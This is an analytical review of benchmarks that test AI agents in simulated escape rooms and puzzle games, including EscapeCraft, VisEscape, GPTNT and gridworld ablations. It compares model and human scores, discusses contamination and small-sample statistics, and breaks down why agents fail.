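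In July 2026, Scale Labs released the complete dataset, so models trained on later data may have seen all the answers in one place. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff falls before this release but after the older archives came out. Epoch AI notes that Scale tested most models after the benchmark first came out and marks their scores with a warning about contamination.

Leakage probably does not explain most of the rise from 13% to 39%. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably do about as well on hard puzzles as on easy ones, since the answer to either is only a word or phrase. If frontier models still score near zero on the hard set, they are probably solving most of the normal puzzles they get right rather than remembering the answers. This evidence is indirect, however, and more people may have discussed the easier puzzles online.

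The pattern puzzles that Toh and colleagues used have been public since 2024, before OpenAI released the reasoning models in their comparison. Tang and Sun argue that drawing questions from television protects their benchmark because new episodes keep appearing. It does so only if researchers keep adding questions and test each model on episodes broadcast after its training data ends. The existing 252 questions come from programmes that had already aired, and viewers may have posted the answers.

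Researchers can also check for leakage directly. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the developers compared models' answers with and without web search. If a model got a question right only with search, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online and removed the question if it was. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes a private set of questions that the developers keep to measure overfitting to the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty has probably seen some of the public ones. The search procedure would be useful for puzzle hunts too, but it would miss answers that a model may have learned from web pages that have since disappeared.

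*Humanity's First Exam* has the strongest protection of these collections against memorised or looked-up answers. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of collecting old ones, and Rojas reports that 432 of the 544 are private and that the tests run without internet access. The question families also help, because a model that has memorised one answer still has to solve that question's three variants.

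## Simulated rooms with free movement and time limits

In a simulated room, unlike in a puzzle on a page, the agent has to find the clues. Much of the published evidence on this comes from EscapeCraft, an environment Wang and colleagues built in 2025, and its benchmark, MM-Escape. VisEscape gives the agent a list of actions to choose from, but an EscapeCraft agent has to decide how far to move and turn.

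### How EscapeCraft builds a room

A program generates each room from a file that lists the furniture, its position and which objects the player can use. The rooms are kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms with about 15 to 20 objects each, most of them useless to the player.

The puzzle is an ordered list of things to obtain or open, which Wang and colleagues call a prop chain. In one chain, a note gives a code, the code opens a box, the box contains a key and the key opens the door. The length of the chain sets the difficulty. At level 1 the agent only has to find the door and open it. Level 2 adds a key or a code, and level 3 requires both. The agent fails if it hasn't escaped after 50 steps at level 1, 75 at level 2 or 100 at level 3.

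Wang and colleagues count 63 scenes in the benchmark. Of these, 43 are single rooms, with 11 at each of the first two levels and 21 at the third. They also join pairs of rooms, but their counts for these scenes don't quite add up to the remaining 20.

A program generates the rooms, so a model can't have memorised a walkthrough, as it could have for *Portal*. But the puzzle chains use the same few parts each time, and the agent gets help with them. The prompt includes a hint that a locked door probably needs a key or a password, and an agent that tries a locked object learns what kind of item opens it. The rooms therefore test searching, moving and aiming much more than clever deduction.

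### One escape, action by action

Wang and colleagues show a run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, found a key and left through the door in 14 steps. At each step the model receives the current view and fills in a form with fields for how many metres to move, how many degrees to turn or tilt the view, whether to grab, which item to use, what to type, and the reason for these choices. The model can fill in several fields at once, so a single step may combine a turn, a walk and a grab.

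For the first four steps, Gemini only turned on the spot to look around the room. It had seen some tables, so it then walked towards them with its view tilted down, and the key came into sight on a tabletop at steps 5 and 6.

The agent can grab an object only if it is close enough and the red dot marking the centre of its view is on the object. If the dot is on the table beside the key, for example, the grab fails, and the agent has to adjust its angle or position and try again. After a successful grab, the next message lists the key among the agent's belongings with an identification number.

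To open a locked door, the agent has to put the dot on the door, set the grab field to true and enter the key's number as the item to use. Gemini was close to the door by step 10, but it turned and tilted its view until step 14 before finding it. It therefore spent roughly a third of the run looking for a large object a short distance away, though people also needed about 14 steps at this level.

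### People and models in 2025

The table shows the share of rooms that people and the three best-known models escaped, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column averages the levels, weighting each equally.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% (5.7) | 100% (13.6) | 100% (21.5) | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% (11.3) | 73% (36.7) | 71% (50.2) | 81% |
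| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% (21.2) | 55% (47.8) | 47% (73.2) | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% (22.1) | 45% (57.5) | 40% (82.4) | 53% |

Smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.2 11B, an open model from Meta, escaped about two thirds of the level 1 rooms and none of the others, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision never escaped.

GPT-4o took about twice as many steps as people at level 1 and well over twice as many at the other levels. But these averages count each failed episode as the full 75 or 100 steps, so they overstate how many steps the model took when it escaped. At level 2, GPT-4o took 404 steps over 11 episodes. Its three failures account for 225 of those, which leaves 179 steps for eight escapes, or about 22 each. That is still more than the human average of 13.6, but the gap is much smaller, and the rooms it escaped may have been the easier ones.

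The difference in aim was larger. At level 3, 75% of people's grabs succeeded, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's and 10% of Gemini's.

Small errors add up over longer chains of steps, even when the agent doesn't have to walk anywhere. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), agents solve escape puzzles by calling software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92% of the shortest puzzles but only 13% of the longest ones, even though it solved 74% of their individual parts on average.

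### Where each model got stuck

The models failed in different ways. As an episode went on, GPT-4o tended to repeat its earlier movements and go back over places it had already searched. Gemini and Claude often got stuck in corners. Phi-3 mostly rotated on the spot and did not recognise doors. Llama grabbed at whatever was in front of it. Almost half its steps at level 2 were grabs, and about 3% of those worked.

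Comparing how often a model obtained the key or code with how often it escaped helps show where it had trouble. Each level 2 room has one such item. Claude obtained it in only six of the 11 rooms but escaped from five of those six, so its main difficulty was searching. Gemini obtained it in ten rooms but escaped from only six, running out of steps in the other four. The escape rate alone would suggest that Gemini was slightly better than Claude, but it was much better at finding the item and worse at escaping once it had it.

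The models also took inefficient routes. In both GPT-4o's and Gemini's episodes, the distance walked had almost no correlation with the length of the shortest possible route, which suggests that most of the walking was wandering.

Wang and colleagues also tried a room in which the code was a pattern of numbers on the wall. When the pattern was near the door, GPT-4o read it immediately and left within five steps. When they moved it further away, GPT-4o walked back and forth between the bed and the wall until it ran out of steps. Since GPT-4o had read the same pattern earlier, it probably failed to connect the pattern to a door that was no longer in view, though this is only one room. Gemini saw the pattern in both positions but never treated it as a code.

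Reasoning at length before answering did not obviously help. OpenAI's o1 escaped the same number of level 2 rooms as GPT-4o but needed more steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grabs succeeded almost twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it escaped only one more room.

In the two-room scenes, the second room has two doors, and the agent has to work out which one it came through. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a record of a successful nine-step escape from the first room. With this help, GPT-4o escaped in nine of the ten scenes that paired a level 1 room with a level 2 room. When it had to escape the first room by itself, its escape rate in scenes with a level 2 second room fell to about 50%.

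### Escaping by accident

An agent can make progress by accident, like the one that aimed at a television and picked up a key. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o compare the agent's stated reason for an action with the room's feedback. GPT-4o scores the action 1 if the agent interacted with the object it intended to and 0 if it interacted with something else. The average score is the agent's intent-outcome consistency.

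At level 3, consistency was 26.5% for GPT-4o, 26.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents completed many steps by accident.

This may be right, but it depends on which actions the average covers, and the paper doesn't specify them exactly. The main text introduces the measure as a check on successful grabs, but the supplement to the conference version of the paper, *How Do Multimodal Large Language Models Handle Complex Multimodal Reasoning?* (2025), describes the judge as scoring the agent after each interaction, which could include failed ones.

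If GPT-4o's 26.5% consistency covers only successful grabs, almost three quarters of its successes were accidents. If it covers every attempt, and the judge gave each failed one a 0, then about 85% of the successes were intended, since 31.4% of GPT-4o's grabs succeeded and 26.5 ÷ 31.4 is about 0.85. Gemini's numbers don't fit this second reading unless the judge gave credit for some failed attempts, because its consistency is higher than its 10.4% rate of successful grabs.

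A score of 0 can also reflect a failure of perception rather than luck. One example in the judge's instructions is an agent that says it will try the code 1264 on a microwave but opens a box instead. The judge has to mark this as inconsistent, even though the agent had found the right code and understood that it belonged to a locked container. The agent had either misidentified the box or aimed badly.

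GPT-4o also judged its own episodes along with those of its competitors. Having people score a few hundred of the same actions would show how reliable the judge is and whether it scores its own episodes too generously. For now, the measure is decent evidence that accidental progress happens, but it can't reliably show how often.

### Sounds, false clues and clues that vanish

*Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EscapeCraft-4D, a version released in March 2026 that adds sound and time. In the original rooms, nothing changes while the agent searches. Some sounds in the new version play continuously, such as wind outside the exit, and get louder as the agent approaches. Others are recorded messages that the agent has to switch on when it is close to the right object and facing it. At level 2, one of these messages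 gives the code for the door, and level 3 adds another object to find. The levels therefore differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, as do the step limits, which are now 50, 65 and 80.

In the timed rooms, a recording tells the agent where a code will appear. The code stays there for 20 seconds and then disappears for good. If the agent finds it after *t* seconds and the limit is *T*, its score is

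score = 1 − *t*/*T*

and an agent that doesn't find the code in time gets 0. The clock runs according to what the agent does. Walking takes one second for every two metres, turning takes one second for every 60 degrees, and a grab takes half a second. An agent that turns halfway round, walks four metres and turns another 60 degrees has used 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 seconds, so if it then sees the code it scores 1 − 6/20, or 0.7.

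The time the model spends thinking doesn't count, so the score measures only whether the agent takes an efficient route to the clue.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 47% on this score, and an agent built from two versions of GPT-4o, one of which handled the sound, averaged 68%. These averages combine speed with reliability. A model could score 47% by always finding the code after about 10.6 seconds, or by finding it almost immediately in half the rooms and missing it in the rest.

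Gemini 3 Pro escaped 100% of the ordinary rooms at level 1, 73% at level 2 and 27% at level 3. Dong and colleagues also made rooms with a distractor, a second recording that contains irrelevant numbers. The table gives the number of escapes in each set of 11 rooms.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 with distractor | Level 3 | Level 3 with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
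| GPT-4o agent | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues count an agent as misled if it acts on the false recording within three steps of hearing it. By this measure, the GPT-4o agent was misled every time it switched on the distractor, and Gemini only 22% of the time. But the GPT-4o agent escaped most of these rooms. Entering a wrong code takes only a step or two, so trying every number it hears is a sensible strategy. The measure doesn't distinguish an agent that does this from one that believes the false clue.

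The sounds helped the agents. When Dong and colleagues removed the sound of wind from the level 1 rooms, the agents took longer routes and were less likely to reach the area around the exit.

They also repeated the consistency measure at level 3, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% and the GPT-4o agent 37%. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 28% but made no successful grabs at that level, so the average in this study must include something other than successful grabs, possibly attempts to switch on recordings.

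### What 11 rooms can show

Both Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-4o agent escaped the hardest level more often with a distractor than without one. Chance is a much more likely explanation than any benefit from false clues, because 11 rooms are too few to measure an escape rate precisely.

Gemini's eight escapes in 11 level 2 rooms give a rate of 73%. To see how far this could be from the rate it would achieve over a very large number of such rooms, one can calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well with small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of rooms and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

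(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 8 escapes out of 11, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the escape rate runs from about 43% to 90%. The result is compatible with a model that fails more than half the time and with one that escapes about nine times in ten.

At level 3, Gemini's three escapes without the distractor give an interval of 10% to 57%, and its seven escapes with it give 35% to 85%. Even if the two sets of rooms were equally hard, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The GPT-4o agent's difference was only two rooms. Dong and colleagues also generated separate rooms for the distractor levels, so those rooms could have had easier layouts. Testing the same rooms with and without the second recording would have been better.

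Gemini's escape rate almost certainly does fall as difficulty rises. Its 11 escapes at level 1 give an interval of 74% to 100%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for level 3 without a distractor.

Many of the comparisons from 2025 are weaker. GPT-4o escaped two more level 2 rooms than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which by itself is very little evidence that it was the stronger model. Over all 43 single rooms, GPT-4o escaped 34 and Gemini escaped 25, which is better evidence but still not conclusive. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Gemini does better in level 3 rooms when the note comes before the key, because it escaped seven of 11 rooms in that order and three of ten in the other. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

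About 75 rooms per level would narrow the confidence interval for a rate of 73% to roughly ten points on either side. EscapeCraft can generate more rooms automatically, so the main obstacle is presumably the cost of running the models. The interval accounts only for chance in which rooms the program generated, not for the ways they all differ from a real escape room.

### Defusing a bomb while the clock runs

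In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), time spent thinking counts against the limit. The benchmark uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which two players have to defuse a bomb covered in small puzzles. Only one player can see the bomb, and only the other has the manual. They have to describe wires, symbols and serial numbers to each other before the countdown ends, and a third mistake sets off the bomb.

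Two copies of the same model tried to defuse ten bombs from the game's easier levels, each with three or four puzzles. None of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defused any of the bombs in real time. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 of the ten.

Failing all ten bombs does not show decisively that a model does worse than people, because the Wilson interval for its success rate extends to 28%, the same as the human average. The results on individual puzzles are better evidence. People solved 20.8 of the 34 on average and the worst pair solved 18, while Sonnet 4.6, the best model in real time, solved five.

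The human comparison also has limits. The people talked while the models typed, and 11 of the 20 people had played the game before. The models could consult the whole manual and an exact record of the conversation at any time.

Parekh and colleagues then paused the clock while the models generated their replies and deducted three seconds for each turn. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one bomb each. The pause also changed how GPT-5.2 failed. With the clock paused, it usually failed by making three mistakes. In real time, it had nearly always run out of time before it could make them.

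They describe the paused version as an upper limit on what the models can do without time pressure, but that limit is probably too low. They had switched off extended reasoning for every model, because in early trials it used up about a minute of game time per turn, and they capped each reply at 1,000 tokens. Both choices make sense with a running clock, but a model could use the extra reasoning freely when the clock is paused. The result is therefore better evidence of how the models perform with quick replies than of the best they could achieve.

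With the clock paused, the five models solved an average of 24% of single-puzzle bombs when playing with a copy of themselves. A single agent that had both the bomb and the manual solved 25%, so the need to communicate can't explain most of the failures, although it mattered more when different models worked together. The models did worst on puzzles that required tracking something over several turns, such as a growing sequence of coloured flashes or a position in a maze. After one mistake, the most common next event was another mistake.

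The models were also weak at counting. On separate questions about pictures of the bomb, they read letters and numbers correctly 89% of the time but counted objects correctly only 46% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these questions but was far behind Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the game with the clock paused, so good vision was not enough to do well in the game.

Recall from training helped in some cases, since the game dates from 2015 and its manual is online. Without the manual or a partner, GPT-5.2 still solved all ten bombs that had only a simple wire puzzle. A random player would have solved about 14% of them.

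### Rooms and models without scores

*VirtualEnv* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic simulator with four levels of escape room. The first has a single clue, the second requires an intermediate puzzle, the third combines clues from two separate puzzles, and the fourth includes one true clue and one false one. These rooms would be a useful addition to EscapeCraft, whose chains require little deduction. However, the paper reports success rates only for household tasks, such as preparing food or cleaning a room, and not for the escape rooms.

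The household results do support one finding from EscapeCraft. Finding an object was the hardest of the five tasks for every model, with success rates between 40% and 70%. In the most common failure, which made up 30% of the total, the agent kept returning to the same rooms without finding its target, much as GPT-4o had done in 2025.

Nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on MM-Escape, EscapeCraft-4D, GPTNT or VirtualEnv's escape rooms. The newest models with scores are from the generation of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best-known EscapeCraft results come from models about two years old. GPT-6 Astra completed *Portal*, so it would probably escape far more of these rooms than GPT-4o did. However, EscapeCraft doesn't provide the coordinates that Astra had in *Portal*, so an agent there has to recognise from the picture alone that it is stuck in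 a corner.

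## Rooms played from a list of actions: VisEscape

At each step in VisEscape, an agent picks from a list of available actions, so it can't get stuck in a corner or miss a key by aiming badly. Models still did far worse than in EscapeCraft, which suggests that steering and aiming weren't the main difficulty there. GPT-4o escaped 81% of the single rooms in MM-Escape, averaged over the three levels, but only 3% of the rooms in VisEscape.

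### A room made of pictures

Lim and colleagues built 20 rooms, each with four walls, about six pieces of furniture and about five smaller items. They rendered every view in advance, an average of 54 per room. The agent starts with a view of one wall. It can turn to another wall, or inspect a piece of furniture and then an item in it. Each inspection produces a close-up.

Each room is programmed as a finite state machine, a list of the states the room can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. A chest with two drawers, for example, has four states, because each drawer can be open or shut. If there is a key in the lower drawer, the agent can see and take it only in the two states where that drawer is open.

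The agent chooses most actions from the list, such as unlocking a wardrobe with a key, but it has to type in the code for a code lock. The code comes from what Lim and colleagues call a visual quiz, in which a clue elsewhere in the room shares a feature with the lock, such as a colour or a symbol. They deliberately placed clues and locks far apart, and nothing tells the agent which clue belongs to which lock. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several combinations on a locked box, then recalled a poster on the east wall and guessed that the code might be the prime numbers on it.

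Every room has a fixed sequence of checkpoints that the agent must complete before it can leave, so its progress can be measured. On average, a room has 8.4 checkpoints and a shortest solution of 27.2 steps. Lim and colleagues ran each model three times in each room, for 60 episodes in total. They stopped an episode after 300 steps, or sooner if the agent went 100 steps without reaching a new checkpoint.

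### How the 2025 models did

The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. With the basic agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet escaped about 6% of the time, GPT-4o 3% and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B 2%. The other seven, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, never escaped. (The paper gives Claude's rate as 6.3% in one table and 6.7% in another. The second figure matches four escapes in 60.)

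These rates represent four, two and one escapes, far too few to rank the models. The order is different for the share of checkpoints completed, where Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with 18.5% and Claude completed 11.1%. More than half of Claude's completed checkpoints came from its four escapes. In its other 56 episodes it completed only about 5% of the checkpoints, usually getting stuck almost immediately.

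Twenty people, some of them new to escape rooms, played four rooms each. They escaped in 82.5% of their attempts, taking an average of 52.8 steps and a little over five minutes. Even people could fail an otherwise good attempt by missing one step. Only one of the four people who tried room 17 got out, although the group completed 97% of the room's checkpoints.

Lim and colleagues also report success weighted by path length, a measure that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for agents that navigate. It gives more credit for a direct escape than for a slow one:

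SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ / max(*P*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent escaped in episode *i* and 0 if it didn't, *L*ᵢ is the number of steps in the shortest solution, and *P*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent took. An agent that leaves a 27-step room in 108 steps scores 27/108, or 0.25, for that episode. If it fails in its other two attempts at the room, its average is 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

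People scored 0.513 on this measure, Claude 0.034 and GPT-4o 0.006. Dividing each score by the escape rate gives an average for successful episodes of about 0.62 for people, 0.50 for Claude and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Claude therefore took fairly direct routes the few times it escaped, and its low overall score came almost entirely from its failures to escape.

### Adding notes and reasoning

The basic agent had a short memory and chose each action without first writing out its reasoning. Lim and colleagues built an improved agent that updated a set of notes every ten steps, recording where things were, which objects it had and hadn't inspected, and which important actions it had tried. It also reasoned before each action and wrote a short analysis of the result afterwards.

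The table shows escape rates for seven of the ten models. The last column is for the improved agent with hints, which Lim and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Basic agent | With notes and reasoning | With hints as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 13.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 25.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
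| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 0% | 0% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro went from no escapes to 15 in 60 episodes, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's rise from two escapes to eight is weaker evidence, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Both estimates assume the three attempts at each room are independent, which they probably aren't.

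Part of the difficulty, then, was that the agents lost track of what they had done, and records of repeated actions support this. With the basic agent, 29% of Claude's attempts to use objects or enter codes repeated earlier ones. This fell to 24% with notes alone, 8.5% with reasoning alone and 5.7% with both. GPT-4o's rate fell from 28% to 26% with notes alone, 20% with reasoning alone and 8% with both. Notes alone helped little because an agent has to stop and consult a list of failed codes to benefit from it.

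With the additions, the agents took fewer steps on average and their path-weighted scores rose, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents became more efficient as well as more successful. But both averages include failed episodes, as in EscapeCraft, so they improve whenever an agent escapes more often, even if its routes are no shorter. In successful episodes alone, Claude's average path-weighted score stayed at about 0.50. GPT-4o's rose from 0.18 to 0.29, though the 0.18 comes from only two escapes.

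The best agent still failed three times in four, so poor record-keeping was not the main obstacle.

### Hints for agents that are stuck

The checkpoints come in a fixed order, so an agent that can't pass one can't reach any after it. Suppose a room has eight checkpoints, and the agent has a 10% chance of passing one of them, a code lock, and a 95% chance of passing each of the others. It escapes about 7% of the time (0.95⁷ × 0.1). If someone gives it the code, it escapes about 70% of the time.

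Lim and colleagues tried something close to this. Whenever the improved agent went 30 steps without reaching a new checkpoint, it received a message with instructions for reaching the next one. Some messages named an action, such as using a key on the wardrobe at the south wall. For a code lock, the message could include the code.

With hints, GPT-4o escaped 95% of the time. This should be compared with the 13.3% it achieved with notes and reasoning, not the basic agent's 3.3%. It used hints for about a fifth of the checkpoints it completed, or about 1.7 per room. It completed about 77% of all checkpoints without a hint, compared with 29% when no hints were available. GPT-4o could evidently do most of what the rooms required, but without hints it rarely got far enough to try.

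GPT-4o probably needed help most often at the code locks. Lim and colleagues found that most failures happened at visual quizzes, and the rooms average about 1.4 of these, close to GPT-4o's 1.7 hints.

VisEscape tested whether the quizzes themselves were too hard by taking one from each room and showing the models the clue and the lock together, and telling them that the two were related. GPT-4o solved nine of the 20 when it had to answer immediately, 13 when it could reason first, and 14 with up to ten tries. Claude solved ten on the first try with reasoning and 14 with up to ten tries.

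So GPT-4o failed about a third of the quizzes even when given the right clue. Those failures only partly explain its results in the rooms. Thirteen rooms have one quiz and seven have two, so an agent that solved each quiz 65% of the time would get past all the quizzes in about 57% of rooms. With notes and reasoning but no hints, GPT-4o escaped only 13%. Much of the remaining difficulty must have been in finding the clue, recognising that it belonged to a particular lock, or passing the other checkpoints.

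Weaker models often stopped looking for clues. Lim and colleagues judged that 70% of the codes LLaVA-v1.6-34B entered were brute-force attempts, meaning it tried combinations without a good reason, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o. Hints helped LLaVA much less, partly because they arrived slowly. An agent that needed a hint for every checkpoint would spend about 250 of its 300 steps waiting.

Lim and colleagues tested the notes and the reasoning separately only with hints on. GPT-4o escaped 92% of the time with notes alone and 95% with reasoning alone, so neither mattered much once it had hints. The open model InternVL2.5-38B escaped 53% of the time with notes alone but only 10% with reasoning alone. These results can't show whether the notes or the reasoning improved Gemini's performance without hints.

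### Captions in place of pictures

Lim and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model write a caption for each picture and a text-only language model choose the actions from the captions. For the open models, the text-only model was the language model at the core of the vision-language model that wrote the captions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini read their own captions, since OpenAI offers no text-only versions of them. The table gives escape rates with notes, reasoning and hints.

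| Model | From pictures | From captions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| InternVL2-40B | 8.3% | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 15.0% | 38.3% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 66.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Three of the four open models did much better with captions, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning from pictures even when they could describe them. The fourth, InternVL2.5-38B, did much worse with them. Without hints, the first three models in the table never escaped with either kind of input. GPT-4o did slightly worse with captions and GPT-4o mini slightly better, but the differences were only two or three episodes.

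The captions may also have made the rooms easier to understand. When the captioning model described a wall or a piece of furniture, its prompt listed the objects there, using information from the game. An agent playing from pictures had to recognise them itself, although its list of actions named the ones it could inspect. Even so, in a check of four models, only 64% to 75% of captions described the state of the room correctly.

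Better evidence comes from changing only the text model. Lim and colleagues kept InternVL2.5-38B as the captioner and replaced the usual text model, Qwen2.5-32B, with one of the same architecture trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The escape rate rose from 35% to 80% with hints, and from 1.7% to 10.3% without them, not far behind GPT-4o. Because the captioner was the same, the improvement came from better reasoning about its descriptions.

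### Why GPT-4o escaped one set of rooms and not the other

In 2025, GPT-4o escaped four out of five rooms in one test and almost never escaped in another. The table compares the two tests.

| | MM-Escape, single rooms | VisEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the puzzle | 1 to 3 stages | 8.4 checkpoints on average |
| Typical clue | A key, or a code written on a note | A picture to match with a lock elsewhere |
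| How the agent acts | Chooses distances and angles, and aims | Picks from a list and types codes |
| Step limit | 50, 75 or 100 | 300 |
| People's average steps | 5.7, 13.6 and 21.5 by level | 52.8 |
| People's escape rate | 100% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o's escape rate | 81% | 3.3% |

The step limits don't explain the gap, because they allowed about five times as many steps as people needed at the hardest level of MM-Escape and nearly six times as many in VisEscape. The way the agent acts doesn't explain it either, since VisEscape removed the aiming problems that made most of GPT-4o's grabs fail in EscapeCraft.

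Longer puzzles explain some of GPT-4o's low escape rate in VisEscape. At the hardest level of MM-Escape, GPT-4o escaped 71% of the rooms. If it was equally likely to complete each of the three stages, its chance per stage was about 89% (0.89³ ≈ 0.71). An agent with the same chance of passing each of 8.4 checkpoints would escape about 38% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because a stage in one test isn't equivalent to a checkpoint in the other, but it suggests that length alone would not have reduced GPT-4o's escape rate to 3%.

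Memory probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues chose models that accept at least 128,000 tokens of input because they considered the record of past moves essential to the task. The basic VisEscape agent lost anything older than 20 steps. But giving GPT-4o notes and time to reason raised its escape rate to only 13%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The remaining difference is largely in the clues. EscapeCraft's clues are obvious, and the agent gets help using them. In VisEscape, the agent has to connect a picture on one wall with a lock on another. GPT-4o had a similar problem in EscapeCraft, where it used the number pattern on the wall as a code only when the pattern was near the door.

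The models also ranked differently in the two tests. In MM-Escape, GPT-4o did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In VisEscape with notes and reasoning, Gemini escaped 15 times, Claude 13 and GPT-4o eight. These counts are too close to establish a new order, but they don't support the old one. Saying that a model can solve escape rooms is therefore too vague without details of the rooms and the help it had. GPT-4o could walk up to a door and use a key, and it could open a long series of locks if it was occasionally given a code, but it could seldom find and solve a whole series of indirect clues by itself.

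Lim and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to the real world, where agents meet more complicated situations and less familiar objects. They also note that a real machine can't pick its movements from a list. It would have to turn a choice like inspecting the safe into continuous motion, which EscapeCraft tests and VisEscape does not.

No later model seems to have a published score on VisEscape. Dong and colleagues cite it but ran Gemini 3 Pro only in their own rooms, and *AgentEscapeBench* tested 16 models on 270 puzzles of its own. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since a complete run of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $50. Current models would probably do much better, because they are far stronger at the extended reasoning that helped most in the caption experiment. But Lim and colleagues have published the rooms and code, so new models may have seen the answers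 in training. Changing the clues and codes before a test would reduce that risk.

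## Experiments that change one thing at a time

An agent can fail to leave a room for at least five reasons. It may have misread the picture, never found out what an object does, done the right things in the wrong order, carried out a good plan badly, or made a mistake and failed to recover. These failures have different remedies. Better vision, for example, won't help an agent that sees a switch clearly but doesn't know it opens a gate.

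An ablation can separate these causes, because it removes or changes one component to measure what it contributed. VisEscape's caption experiment did this by keeping the captions and changing only the model that reasoned from them. Comparing EscapeCraft with VisEscape can't separate the causes, because the two differ in their clues, length and controls.

### Mazes with removable parts

MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld is a set of mazes designed for experiments that change one thing at a time. Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe an early version in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*. The agent sees the whole maze from above and can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare that it is done. The instructions give the goal and the actions but don't explain what any object does.

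The researchers can add or remove four kinds of obstacle without changing the drawing style, the actions or the scoring:

- Keys and doors test whether the agent can operate something familiar from its training. Each key has the same colour as its door.
- Switches and gates test discovery. A switch is a circle on the floor, and toggling it opens a gate elsewhere. Nothing in the picture links the two, so the agent has to experiment.
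- Chains, such as a switch behind a locked door, test whether it does things in the right order.
- Decoys, such as wrong keys, dead switches and dead ends, test whether it recovers from wasted effort. No decoy can make a maze unsolvable.

The mazes are small enough for a program to solve exactly. It uses a breadth-first search, which works out every situation the agent could reach in one action, then every situation it could reach in two, and so on until it finds the goal. A situation includes the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying, and which doors and gates are open. The search therefore gives the smallest possible number of actions, including turns and detours to fetch keys. If *d* is the number of actions still needed, an episode's progress score is

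*p* = 1 − *d*(end)/*d*(start)

Suppose the shortest solution to a maze takes 40 actions, and the agent stops making progress when it still needs 22. Its score is 1 − 22/40, or 0.45. If it ends up no closer to the solution than it began, it scores zero or less. Picking up the right key raises the score because it reduces the number of actions left, while standing next to a goal behind a locked door raises it little. The score measures how far the agent got, regardless of how many actions it used.

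### What the models needed to be told

Before the main test, Guruprasad and colleagues tried 12 set-ups on 15 separate mazes with three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B), for 45 episodes per set-up. In the standard set-up, the model received a picture of the maze, a text description of its current state, pictures of the three previous states and an example of a completed maze, and then chose one action. Each of the other 11 set-ups changed one of these conditions. The table gives the most informative results.

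| Change to the standard set-up | Mazes solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Extended thinking turned on | 30 |
| None | 27 |
| Explanation of each mechanism added | 25 |
| Several steps planned per turn | 20 |
| Previous states removed | 14 |
| Compass directions instead of left and right | 12 |
| Whole solution planned in one turn | 11 |
| Text description of the current state removed | 5 |

Differences of two or three mazes are well within chance, and the fall from 27 to 20 could also be chance, but the fall from 27 to 5 is too large for that. But the text description gave the model two kinds of information: where things were and what its last action had changed. Without the description, the model had to find both in the pictures, so this result alone can't show which was harder to find there.

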